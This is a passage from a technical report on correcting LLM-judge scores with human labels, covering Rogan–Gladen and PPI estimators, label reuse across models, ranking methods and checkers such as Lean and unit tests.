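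Under this assumption, Rogan–Gladen is the only correction covered so far that works with another model's labels. Suppose the labels come from the 90% model in the running example, and the new model has a true score of 50%. The judge passes 61% of the new model's answers.

| Method, using the old model's labels | Estimate for the 50% model |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 90.0% |
| Tenenbein or tuned PPI | 78.6% |
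| Plain PPI | 65.2% |
| Raw pass rate | 61.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50.0% |

Tenenbein's method fails because it assumes that 96.5% of passed answers are correct, as they were for the old model. For the new model the share is 75.4%, because it produces many more wrong answers for the judge to pass by mistake. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When they held the new answers' accuracy at 50% and varied the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75%, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

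Lee and colleagues also tested whether the Rogan–Gladen formula helps when the labels come from the model under test. They measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models. None was accurate enough for the formula to beat using the same number of human labels to evaluate the model directly, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

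Even when the assumption holds, old labels are less informative than new ones. For a new model with a true score of 93%, the 300 old labels and 10,000 new verdicts give a standard error of 2.7 points. About 90 labels on the new model alone would give the same standard error.

### When the new model's mistakes are more persuasive

Suppose the 93% model writes more convincingly than the old one, so the judge catches only 40% of its wrong answers instead of 70%. Sensitivity is still 0.92. The judge passes

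0.93 × 0.92 + 0.07 × 0.60 = 0.8976

and the evaluator, who still believes that specificity is 0.70, calculates

(0.8976 + 0.70 − 1)/0.62 = 0.964

The raw pass rate was 3.2 points too low and the corrected score is 3.4 points too high, so the correction slightly increased the error. It also raised the new model's lead over the old one from 3 points to 6.4.

Epidemiologists call this kind of error differential misclassification. In a study of birth defects, for example, mothers of affected babies may search their memories harder and report more of the medicines they took, which makes the questionnaire more sensitive for them than for other mothers. Such errors can exaggerate a difference between the groups, reverse it or create one where none exists.

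Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an answer's length or style, or the type of prompt, could affect the judge and break their assumption. They suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers. That would help when the models' answers differ in length, but not when their mistakes differ in persuasiveness, because nobody can sort answers by that in advance.

### Why a weak judge magnifies the mismatch

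Write Se′ and Sp′ for the judge's actual error rates on the new model. The pass rate is then higher than the old rates predict by b(Se′ − Se) + (1 − b)(Sp − Sp′). The Rogan–Gladen formula divides the pass rate by J, so it divides this mismatch by J too:

error in the estimate = [b(Se′ − Se) + (1 − b)(Sp − Sp′)]/J

In the example, the error is 0.07 × 0.30/0.62, or 3.4 points. If the judge's J on the old model were 0.2, the same mismatch would cause an error of 10.5 points.

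In the formula, a 30-point fall in specificity has a limited effect on the estimate because only 7% of the new model's answers are wrong. A five-point fall in sensitivity would affect the other 93% and make the estimate 7.5 points too low. For strong models, evaluators should therefore worry most about whether the judge still recognises correct answers.

Fiedler showed that other estimators of this type must also divide by J. Suppose an evaluator adapts tuned PPI by adding λ times the difference between the two models' pass rates to the old model's average label. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, their pass rates differ by J times the difference in their true scores. The estimate is therefore right on average only if λ = 1/J, which makes it identical to Rogan–Gladen. This weight grows without limit as the judge gets worse. When tuned PPI uses labels for the new model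 itself, the weight falls towards zero instead, so a poor judge does little harm.

When the judge has the same error rates on both models, the estimated gap between them is the raw gap divided by J, the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one. If the raw scores put the weaker model ahead, shared calibration will therefore increase its lead instead of correcting the ranking.

### Fiedler's simulations and MMLU-Pro comparison

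Fiedler first simulated two models with a true gap of five points, using judges whose sensitivity and specificity were equal. In one set, J was 0.05 higher for the better model. Even at moderate values of J, the 95% intervals from shared calibration missed the true gap too often, and they missed it more often as J fell. In the other set, J was 0.3 for the weaker model and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the better one. When the difference reached 0.3, shared calibration was more biased than the raw scores. Tuned PPI with separate labels for each model kept coverage close to 95% as J varied, and its estimates stayed fairly stable as the difference in J grew.

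The real-data test used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, with labels from the official answer key. Qwen 2.5 7B served as the existing model with labelled answers, and Gemma 3 12B as the new model without any. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. The experiment used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

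The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points. The PPI column uses the same total number of labels as shared calibration, split equally between the two models.

| Subject | Judge | True lead | Raw scores | Shared calibration | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
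| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Law | Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

Shared calibration produced estimates further from the truth than the raw scores in all eight rows. The raw scores were sometimes accurate only by luck. In law, for example, Mistral Large overrated both models by about 39 points, and the two errors cancelled.

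Shared calibration did worst in biology. Gemma 3 was the better model, but the 95% interval put it 19 to 49 points behind Qwen with Mistral Large as judge, and 12 to 34 points behind with Gemma 4. The main cause was that the judges' sensitivity differed between the two models. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, and the difference was almost the same with Gemma 4. One possible reason is that Gemma 3 more often reached the right answer through thin or faulty reasoning, which the judges were instructed to fail. With Mistral Large's measured error rates, the formula above predicts that shared calibration would underrate Gemma 3 by about 46 points. Its actual estimate was 24.4%, 52 points below the true score of 76.6%.

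Giving each model its own labels helped but did not fully solve the problem in biology. Rogan–Gladen with separate labels gave an interval from −64 to +53 points under Mistral Large, too wide to be useful. Tuned PPI put the right model ahead but overstated its lead by about nine or ten points. Doubling the number of labels hardly changed the estimates, and three of the four PPI intervals for biology excluded the true lead. Fiedler takes this as a warning about very poor judges. Chance may also have contributed, because PPI relies mostly on the labels when judges are this weak. Both judges' estimates used the same labelled questions and missed by similar amounts.

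The maths results show a different risk, which is that shared calibration can mislead even when the judges appear to meet the conditions for sharing. J was moderate for both models and did not differ significantly between them. The models were practically tied, but shared calibration put Gemma 3 behind under both judges, with intervals that excluded zero.

### Judges facing newer models

Fiedler compared two models of similar ability. An evaluator who reuses old labels usually wants to grade a stronger model, and there is evidence that stronger models are harder to judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained nine judges on answers from older models, using three base models and three training methods. The older models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and the newer ones 42% to 50%. In each test the judge saw one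 correct and one wrong answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one.

All nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on newer answers improved accuracy on the same test pairs by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so part of the loss came from unfamiliar answers, not just from harder pairs. The reverse change caused smaller losses. On the older models' answers, the retrained judges were at most 3.3 points less accurate than judges trained on those answers, and were sometimes more accurate.

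These judges were small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and the researchers had trained them for the task. A large general-purpose model may handle new answers better. The experiment also measured accuracy on pairs, so it doesn't show how sensitivity and specificity changed separately. But losses of this size still matter, because a five-point fall in sensitivity shifts the estimate for a model that is 93% accurate by 7.5 points.

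The mismatch can be much larger when a judge grades its own answers. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 favours its own answers, so using error rates measured on other models would badly overrate it.

### Checking whether error rates carry over

Fiedler proposes two diagnostics: J for each model, since a low value makes any correction unreliable, and ΔJ, the difference in J between the models, with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the evaluator should not share calibration between the models. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, as the maths results show. Fiedler also advises reporting sensitivity and specificity for every model, stating whether the models share a calibration set, and making weaker claims when the diagnostics look bad, instead of choosing the estimator with the most favourable result.

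ΔJ can be zero even when shared calibration is biased. Suppose the judge is more lenient towards the new model, so that sensitivity rises by five points and specificity falls by five. J stays at 0.62, so ΔJ is zero, but shared calibration overrates the model by 0.05/0.62, or 8.1 points, whatever its true score. Something similar happened in engineering, where Mistral Large was more lenient towards Gemma 3 on both correct and wrong answers. The interval for ΔJ included zero, yet shared calibration exaggerated Gemma 3's lead by almost 20 points. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the problem, because the interval for the difference in specificity clearly excluded zero.

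Either check requires labels for the new model, which shared calibration was supposed to avoid. A random sample of 300 answers from the 93% model would include only about 21 wrong ones. That is barely enough to detect a fall in specificity from 0.70 to 0.40, given that the old estimate also rests on only 30 wrong answers. With the same 300 labels, tuned PPI would estimate the model's score directly with a standard error of 1.4 points, so an evaluator with enough labels to test the assumption doesn't need shared calibration.

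Fiedler suggests that once evaluators have shown that a judge's error rates are stable across a set of models, they can recover some of the savings in labelling by sharing calibration in later evaluations of those models. This could suit a team that grades the same few models every week, provided the questions stay similar.

Changing the judge is a safer form of reuse, because whether an answer is correct does not depend on who grades it. When a better judge comes out, the evaluator can run it on the answers that experts have already labelled and measure its error rates without buying more labels. However, using the same labels to choose the best of several judges and then to make the correction would be double-dipping. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, recommend keeping a separate set of labels for choosing the judge.

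### Bounds on the judge's error rates

An evaluator who doubts that error rates carry over exactly may instead assume a range for each, such as a sensitivity between 0.90 and 0.94 and a specificity between 0.60 and 0.80. For the 93% model, whose pass rate was 89.8%, these ranges allow any true score from 92.1% to 99.7%. That is less precise than 300 new labels, which give a 95% interval about six points wide. Halving both ranges narrows the result to 94.4–98.1%, but this excludes the true score because the actual specificity is 0.40.

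Recent methods combine such bounds with labels. Feng and colleagues developed a test to certify that a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test converts the limit into the share of answers the judge should mark as failures at that limit, then makes this threshold stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

The model in the running example is wrong 10% of the time, and the limit here is 15%. The judge marks 14.2% of its answers wrong, and would mark 17.3% wrong if the model were exactly at the limit. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the model would almost certainly pass. When the evaluator estimates them from 300 labels, the threshold for passing drops to 14.1%, and the model passes only about half the time. Using the 300 labels alone, without a judge, the evaluator would certify the model about 82% of the time.

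Feng and colleagues call the loss from estimating the error rates the "Oracle Gap". In their experiments on toxic comments and unsafe replies, PPI usually beat their test, but neither matched a version of the test given the true rates. Stating bounds on the rates narrowed the gap, especially with fewer than 50 labels. The researchers already knew the true rates, and their tightest bounds were within 1% to 5% of them, so the results show how much correct bounds can help, but not how often evaluators can supply them. If the bounds are wrong, the test may certify unsafe models more often than its stated 5% error rate allows.

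*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* applies the same idea to estimating a score. In principle, its bounds on the judge's error rates can come from outside knowledge, but in the experiments they came from labels on the evaluated model's own answers, so the method still needed labels for the new model. The bounds keep the estimated error rates from taking implausible values, which reduces variance but adds a small bias. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, equivalent to roughly 10% more labels, and by up to about 30% when the method also grouped answers by the judge's confidence.

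Fixing the error rates at values from an earlier model would save far more labels if those values were right. By the paper's formula, if the rates were known exactly, the 300 labels in the running example would be worth about 3,000. If the values are wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data cannot remove. For example, if an evaluator buys 300 labels for the 93% model but fixes specificity at the old 0.70, the judge's 9,700 further verdicts outweigh the labels and pull the estimate up to about 95.8%, with a stated standard error of only 0.4 points.

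The paper's results also show how accurate borrowed error rates need to be. With 300 labels and 9,700 further verdicts on a model that is 90% accurate, using fixed rates beats estimating them only if the assumed sensitivity is within about one percentage point of the truth when the specificity is exactly right, or the assumed specificity is within about nine points when the sensitivity is exactly right. In Fiedler's maths comparison, the judges' sensitivity differed by four to six points between the two models, even though the judges seemed to treat both alike.

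## Comparing and ranking models

Evaluators usually score a new model to compare it with another. The judge's raw verdicts can rank two models in the wrong order, and correcting them with the judge's error rates on a different model can make the mistake worse, so each model needs its own ground-truth labels. The number of labels needed depends on the variance of the difference between the two models' scores, which can be much larger or smaller than the variance of either score.

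Suppose a model with a true score of 93% has answered the same 10,000 questions as the 90% model in the running example. If experts label 300 answers from each model, on different questions, the two variances add up:

√(0.0900/300 + 0.0651/300) = 0.0227

With a standard error of 2.27 points, the evaluator would detect the three-point gap only about a quarter of the time.

### Labelling both models' answers to the same questions

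Strong models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose their results overlap as follows.

| | 93% model right | 93% model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% model right | 88% | 2% | 90% |
| 90% model wrong | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Total | 93% | 7% | 100% |

If experts label both models' answers to the same 300 questions, the evaluator can subtract one label from the other. The difference is 0 on the 93% of questions where both models are right or both are wrong, so hard questions no longer add noise. The variance is the share of questions with different results, minus the square of the gap:

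√((0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03²)/300) = 0.0152

The standard error falls to 1.52 points with the same 600 labels. Matching that on separate questions would take 2.2 times as many labels. The chance of detecting the gap rises to about 50%. Raising it to 80% would take about 600 questions, or 1,200 labels, and cost $103,000.

*Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluating language models, recommends McNemar's test for comparisons like this. The test uses only the questions on which the models' results differ. With 300 questions, the results would differ on about 21, and the better model would typically win 15 of these and the other model six. Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so this result would not be significant.

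The evaluator can save far more labels if the answers are short enough to compare directly. When two models give the same final answer, they score the same whatever the correct answer is, so that question needs no label. If the models' answers differ on 10% of the questions, using all 300 labels on a random sample of those questions would reduce the standard error of the gap to about 0.46 points. This method needs no judge, but it does not work for essays or proofs, which are almost never identical.

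### Weighting the judge for a gap

PPI can also estimate the gap between two models' scores. Dorner and colleagues note that errors in the two estimates may cancel when the evaluator subtracts them, so the weights on the verdicts that are best for each score are not necessarily best for the gap. They derive a pair of weights that directly minimises the variance of the estimated gap.

With unlimited verdicts, the best weights for estimating each model's score separately in this example are 0.46 for the 90% model and 0.37 for the 93% model. The table shows how well these weights work for estimating the gap between the models under two assumptions about the judge. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases.

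| Judge's errors on the two models | Label-saving factor with separate weights | Best weights for the gap | Factor with those weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1.03 | 0.26 and 0.17 | 1.17 |
| Same verdict when both answers are right or both wrong | 1.67 | 0.93 and 0.91 | 2.34 |

If the judge's errors on the two models are unrelated, subtracting one model's verdict from the other's combines both sets of errors, and the judge deserves little weight. If it makes the same mistakes on both models, those mistakes cancel and it deserves almost full weight. In the second case, the factor is above 2 even though the judge's agreement is no higher than either model's score. The ceiling theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers a single yes/no score, while a gap can be −1, 0 or 1 on each question.

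Choosing new weights for each pair gives each model a different estimated score in every comparison, and Dorner and colleagues note that the resulting ranking may not be transitive. For example, model X might beat Y by 90.5% to 90.0%, Y might beat Z by 90.2% to 89.9%, and Z might beat X by 90.1% to 89.6%. An evaluator who needs a single ranking can avoid this by giving each model one weight and accepting a somewhat larger variance.

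Correcting the gap can also reveal an improvement that the judge missed. Arawjo simulated two versions of 60 items. The second version was better but shorter, and the judge preferred long texts. In the raw scores, the second version was 0.08 points behind on a 25-point scale. After correction with 15 labelled items, it was 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. This paired correction works only if experts label the same items in every version.

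### Pairwise win rates

In a pairwise comparison, each label already describes the gap between the models. If the models are evenly matched and the judge is equally good at recognising wins and losses, then b = r = 0.5 and Se = Sp = A. The squared correlation is therefore J², or (2A − 1)², and with unlimited verdicts

label-saving factor = 1/(1 − (2A − 1)²) = 1/(4A(1 − A))

| Agreement with human choices | Label-saving factor |
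|---|---|
| 68% | 1.15 |
| 80% | 1.6 |
| 85% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.8 |

The factor-of-two ceiling does not apply to evenly matched models, but judges of human preferences rarely reach the 85% agreement needed to save half the labels. GPT-5.2 reached only 68%. Zhou and colleagues reported that an off-the-shelf judge saved up to 12.2% of human labels.

Disagreement between people limits even a perfect judge. In GDPval, experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons. If a judge predicted exactly what share of experts would prefer each answer, the variance left in one expert's choice would be half the disagreement rate, or 0.145, by the same reasoning as in the proof of the ceiling. Without the judge, the variance is 0.25 for evenly matched models, so the factor would be 1.72. Replacing single opinions with majority votes raises this limit, but each label then costs several times as much.

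### Debiased Bradley–Terry scores

Leaderboards have to combine comparisons among many models. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength ζ and assumes that

probability that B beats A = 1/(1 + e^(ζ_A − ζ_B))

A difference in strength of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% win rate for the stronger model. Logistic regression finds the strengths that minimise the average loss, which is large when the strengths make the observed results unlikely.

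Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied tuned PPI to this loss:

corrected loss = loss on human votes + λ × (loss on verdicts for unlabelled comparisons − loss on verdicts for labelled comparisons)

The two losses on verdicts cancel on average, so the judge's preferences do not bias the overall loss. The evaluator then chooses the strengths that minimise this loss.

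They tested this on 16,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between 20 models, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The effective number of human votes rose by 20% to 25%, so 300 votes were as informative as 360 to 375 without the judge. With 200 votes and various judges, the increase was 20% to 35%. The estimated rankings were also closer to the ranking based on all the votes.

A small gain in precision can improve a ranking considerably. When Boyeau and colleagues ranked protein models, they treated models with overlapping intervals as tied. With 1,000 labels, tuned PPI raised the effective sample size by only about half, but the correlation between estimated and true ranks was five times as high.

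The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, but real votes may not be. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) extends debiasing to ranking scores that do not need the Bradley–Terry model, such as win rates. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses human votes on earlier models to give a quick first estimate of a new model's win rate or Bradley–Terry score, but the method requires the new model to be comparable to the earlier ones.

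### Rank sets

A list of estimated scores gives every model a single position, even when the data cannot determine it. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, instead give each model a rank set, which is the range of positions it could plausibly hold. They estimate every model's win rate against the others with PPI, together with the covariances between the estimates. Two models count as separated if

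difference in win rates > c × standard error of the difference

where c depends on the number of models and the confidence level. For 95% confidence, c is 3.08 with four models and 4.59 with 12. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse.

Suppose four models have the win rates below, and the standard error of each difference is 2.5 points. Two models are separated if their win rates differ by more than 7.7 points.

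| Model | Win rate | Simultaneous 95% interval | Rank set |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 60% | 55.3–64.7% | 1–2 |
| X | 54% | 49.3–58.7% | 1–3 |
| Y | 48% | 43.3–52.7% | 2–3 |
| Z | 38% | 33.3–42.7% | 4 |

W is clearly better than Y, but X could be equal to either. This precision requires about 2,100 human votes, or about 1,700 with a judge that raises the effective number of votes by a quarter.

Chatzi and colleagues proved that, as the number of human votes grows, the rank sets contain all the models' true ranks at once with at least the chosen probability. In their experiment with 12 models on Chatbot Arena, they used 6,336 comparisons at a time and gave the method the human votes for 990 of them, or 15 per pair of models. When they ranked the models by GPT-4's verdicts alone, the most likely positions of seven models, including the top two, differed from their positions in the ranking from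 all 6,336 human votes. Combining the verdicts with the 990 human votes reduced the number of mismatches to three.

The rule for separating models is stricter than a ranking requires because it protects against errors in every possible combination of the win rates, not just the differences between pairs. With 12 models, it requires a difference of 4.6 standard errors, while the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate equally among all 66 pairs, requires only 3.4. The stricter threshold takes about 1.9 times as many votes to separate the same two models, which outweighs the votes saved by using most judges.

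### Ranking metrics for search results

Precision@K, a common measure of search quality, is the average share of the top K results that are relevant. Experts label individual results, but the score is for the whole query. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapted PPI to this case at Amazon. The judge gives each result a probability of being relevant, and the method sums over all 2^K combinations of relevant and irrelevant results to get the query's expected score. For Precision@K, this sum is the average of the K probabilities.

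One study combined 30 labelled queries from ESCI, a public set of shopping searches, with 60,000 judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. This cut the standard error of Precision@4 from 4.45 points to 3.50, as much as having 1.6 times as many labels would. The cheaper Claude 3 Haiku cut it to 3.86, equivalent to 1.3 times as many labels, for $79 instead of $946. However, another experiment in the paper, with what appears to be the same Sonnet setup, shows no improvement, with a standard error of 4.45 points. The researchers also used the labelled queries to recalibrate the judge's probabilities, and this reuse may bias the estimates.

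Divekar and Majumder then used the method to choose between two ways of rewriting customers' search queries. Experts labelled results for 100 queries in two hours, and Sonnet judged another 8,400. The table gives the estimates under a strict definition of relevance. The published levels are disguised for confidentiality.

| | Labels alone: version 1 | Labels alone: version 2 | Corrected: version 1 | Corrected: version 2 |
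|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision@1 | 64.6% | 62.6% | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| Precision@2 | 64.1% | 62.6% | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| Precision@4 | 65.7% | 63.6% | 60.3% | 59.4% |

In a live test, version 1 raised daily sales by 4.1% and version 2 by 1.7%. This is weak evidence for the paper's method, although the paper presents it as confirmation. The corrected estimates put version 1 first on only one of these three measures, and on two of three under a looser definition of relevance. The labels alone put it first in all six comparisons. The corrected estimates for the two versions always differ by less than one point, and the paper gives no intervals for these differences. Both versions clearly beat the existing search on every measure.

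In the follow-up, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) summarises the same results and acknowledges that the method is untested on other measures, such as the factual accuracy of each claim in an answer.

### Multiple comparisons

The more models an evaluator compares, the more likely one of them leads by luck. Four equally good models form six pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level produces at least one false difference about 20% of the time.

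Arawjo illustrated the problem with eight prompts for a small model that sorts support tickets. Picking the prompt with the highest score on 20 tickets would select a prompt worse than the best one 43% of the time. At least one of the 28 pairwise intervals from a standard bootstrap missed the true difference about 90% of the time, even after correction for multiple comparisons. With the intervals Arawjo recommends, this happened 0.6% of the time. Those intervals rarely distinguished the prompts with 20 tickets, but with 80 they ruled out the worst prompt 97% of the time and never ruled out the best one.

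Using a judge can still help when tests are corrected for multiple comparisons. In Arawjo's simulations with three groups, corrected tests that used a judge detected real differences about nine percentage points more often than tests on the labels alone. Some corrections, such as the Romano–Wolf procedure, are less strict than Bonferroni because they account for the correlation between comparisons that share the same questions.

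### Ties between answers

People often consider two answers equally good, and how an evaluator counts these ties can change a ranking. Suppose model X wins 40% of its comparisons, loses 20% and ties 40%, while model Y wins 45%, loses 45% and ties 10%. X leads by 60% to 50% if a tie counts as half a win, and by 67% to 50% if the evaluator drops ties. Chatzi and colleagues count a tie as a win for neither model, which would put Y ahead by 45% to 40%. The evaluator should choose a rule before seeing the results and apply it to both the votes and the verdicts.

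Ties may come from a judge's sensitivity to the order of the texts rather than from a judgment that they are equally good. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 compared pairs of texts in both orders. It almost never rated a pair equal, but 22.8% of comparisons ended in a tie because its choice changed when the order did. It preferred the first text 58.1% of the time.

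Showing each pair of answers in both orders balances out the judge's preference for one position, but the judge may still disagree with people about quality. *DIAL* (2026) therefore corrects for position first and then uses human comparisons to decide how far to trust the judge. Preferences for a style are harder to remove. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that an evaluator cannot separate such a preference from quality using the verdicts alone. The evaluator also needs either some trusted labels or comparisons in which the same content appears in different styles.

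### Reporting when the top models cannot be separated

*PerfArena* (2026), which ranks 13 language models by the performance of the code they write, uses the term "tied leader" for every model that no other model significantly beats. In the four-model example, W and X would be tied leaders, but Y would not, because W is clearly better than Y. Calling W and X tied leaders is more accurate than naming W the winner, though the estimated win rates and rank sets should also be reported.

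A tie means only that the data don't show which model is better, so the evaluator should also report the gap with its interval. Suppose one model leads by one point on 300 shared questions, with a standard error of 1.52 points. The 95% interval then runs from about two points worse to four points better. A reader who needs a model within five points of the best could choose either one, for example by price, but detecting a two-point difference would take more data.

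The report should also name the judge and say whether the interval accounts for the judge's errors. *Autorubric* (2026) compared research reports from Google's and OpenAI's Deep Research systems on 65 questions. Google's system scored significantly higher when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge (p = 0.003), but not when Gemini 3 Flash was (p = 0.22). Both tests treat the judge's scores as correct, so neither shows which system experts would prefer. Arawjo recommends reporting the squared correlation between judge and human labels for each model, along with the number of labels and the effective sample size.

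Finally, the evaluator can report how many labels it would take to tell which model is better, and what they would cost. If the true gap is one point and the models' results differ on 7% of questions, the evaluator would need labels for both models on about 5,500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which would cost about $940,000. If the final answers can be compared directly and differ on 10% of questions, labelling about 540 of the questions where they differ would be enough, and would cost about $93,000.

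## Tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it

These drawbacks shrink sharply when a checker makes very few mistakes, and some tasks allow such checkers. Finding the prime factors of a 600-digit number may be impossible in practice, but anyone with a computer can check proposed factors by multiplying them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues call this difference "verification asymmetry" in *Variation in Verification* (2025), borrowing the term from Wei. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to psychology, where recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, and to the P versus NP problem in computer science, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

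The number of labels a judge can save depends on how often it errs, not on how little work checking takes. An editor can read a legal brief in a tenth of the time it took to write and still miss an invented citation. A judge can exceed the factor-of-two ceiling only if its verdicts are wrong less often than the model's answers, and even then the 2/ε bound given earlier applies.

### A fixed checker and an improving model

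Suppose a checker has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.97. It then agrees with ground truth on 97% of any model's answers, and with unlimited verdicts its factor simplifies to

label-saving factor = 1 + b(1 − b)J²/(Se(1 − Se))

For a model with a true score of 60%, this is 1 + 0.24 × 0.884/0.0291 = 8.3. The last two columns of the table show how many random labels are needed for a standard error of one point.

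| True score | Model errors per checker error | Label-saving factor | Labels without the checker | Labels with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13.3 | 8.3 | 2,400 | 290 |
| 80% | 6.7 | 5.9 | 1,600 | 273 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.7 | 900 | 241 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 2.4 | 475 | 194 |
| 97% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 291 | 154 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 99 | 76 |

When the model is 60% accurate, 96% of the answers the checker rejects are wrong, but when the model is 97% accurate, only half are. To keep a factor of 8.3 on the more accurate model, the checker's error rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.4%.

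Estimating a strong model's score to a given standard error takes fewer labels than estimating a weaker model's, with or without a checker. But strong models also tend to have closer scores, so telling them apart requires a smaller standard error, and the checker saves a smaller share of the labels for these models.

### How well models check answers

The table assumes that the checker's error rates stay the same as models improve, which is probably too optimistic for AI judges. Zhou, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o and 14 open models check one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions without seeing the correct answers. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are harder to spot, so specificity fell substantially as the model being checked got stronger. Sensitivity rose only slightly.

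If specificity fell from 0.97 to 0.80 on the 90% model, the factor would drop from 3.7 to 2.3. A more capable judge may not reverse this drop. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o was little more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B for checking answers from strong models.

Sensitivity depended mainly on difficulty, with judges recognising correct answers more reliably on easy problems. Specificity showed no clear trend with difficulty. One explanation the researchers examined is that a judge often tries to solve the problem itself, gets it wrong, and then marks a correct answer wrong because it differs from its own. This approach loses most of the advantage of checking an answer over producing one.

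Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. They measured "verifier gain", which is the share of correct answers among those the judge passes, minus the model's true score. This is how much accuracy would improve if the model kept trying until the judge passed an answer. Verifier gain also determines the label savings:

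ρ² = verifier gain × J/(1 − r)

In the running example, 96.5% of the answers the judge passes are correct and the true score is 90%, so the verifier gain is 6.5 points and ρ² is 0.065 × 0.62/0.142 = 0.28, as before. If the verifier gain were zero, ρ² would also be zero and using the judge would not reduce the number of labels needed.

The gains were largest when judge and model came from different families, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model judged itself. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to wrongly accept their own answers or those of models in the same family. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model misses a mistake the first time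 it checks an answer, it will probably miss it the second time too.

Mathematical and logical tasks gave consistently higher gains than the other tasks. The evidence for factual tasks is mixed. *The Future of Facts* cites an experiment in which Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, than at producing them. The paper says this is because the questions cover widely known facts, and argues that there is a gap between checking and producing for facts in general. It also cites work on other kinds of tasks in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

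*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can learn to separate correct from incorrect responses while its chance of producing a correct one grows by no more than a constant factor, so a chance close to zero before training can stay close to zero. The paper illustrates this with a one-billion-parameter model trained to check Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route only requires following it, even when finding one is extremely hard.

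### Proof assistants, tests and simulators

A proof assistant such as Lean is the most reliable kind of checker. The user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks the proof. If the kernel accepts it, the formal statement follows from the axioms used. The evaluator should also check that the proof doesn't add its own axioms or use a placeholder for an unproved step.

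The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different there. If a statement's assumptions are contradictory, anything follows from them, and a model can "prove" the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics. The kernel accepts such a proof, but it is wrong by the ground truth the evaluator cares about.

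The number of labels this takes depends on who writes the statement. If it comes with the benchmark, an expert can check it once for all models. If each model writes its own Lean translation of the problem, someone has to check each translation.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they can miss errors on other inputs. For example, a sorting program that deletes duplicates will pass every test in which all the numbers are different. Gaps like this lower the tests' specificity because incorrect programs pass. Tests can also reject correct programs, which lowers sensitivity, if they require something the task never specified, such as an exact error message.

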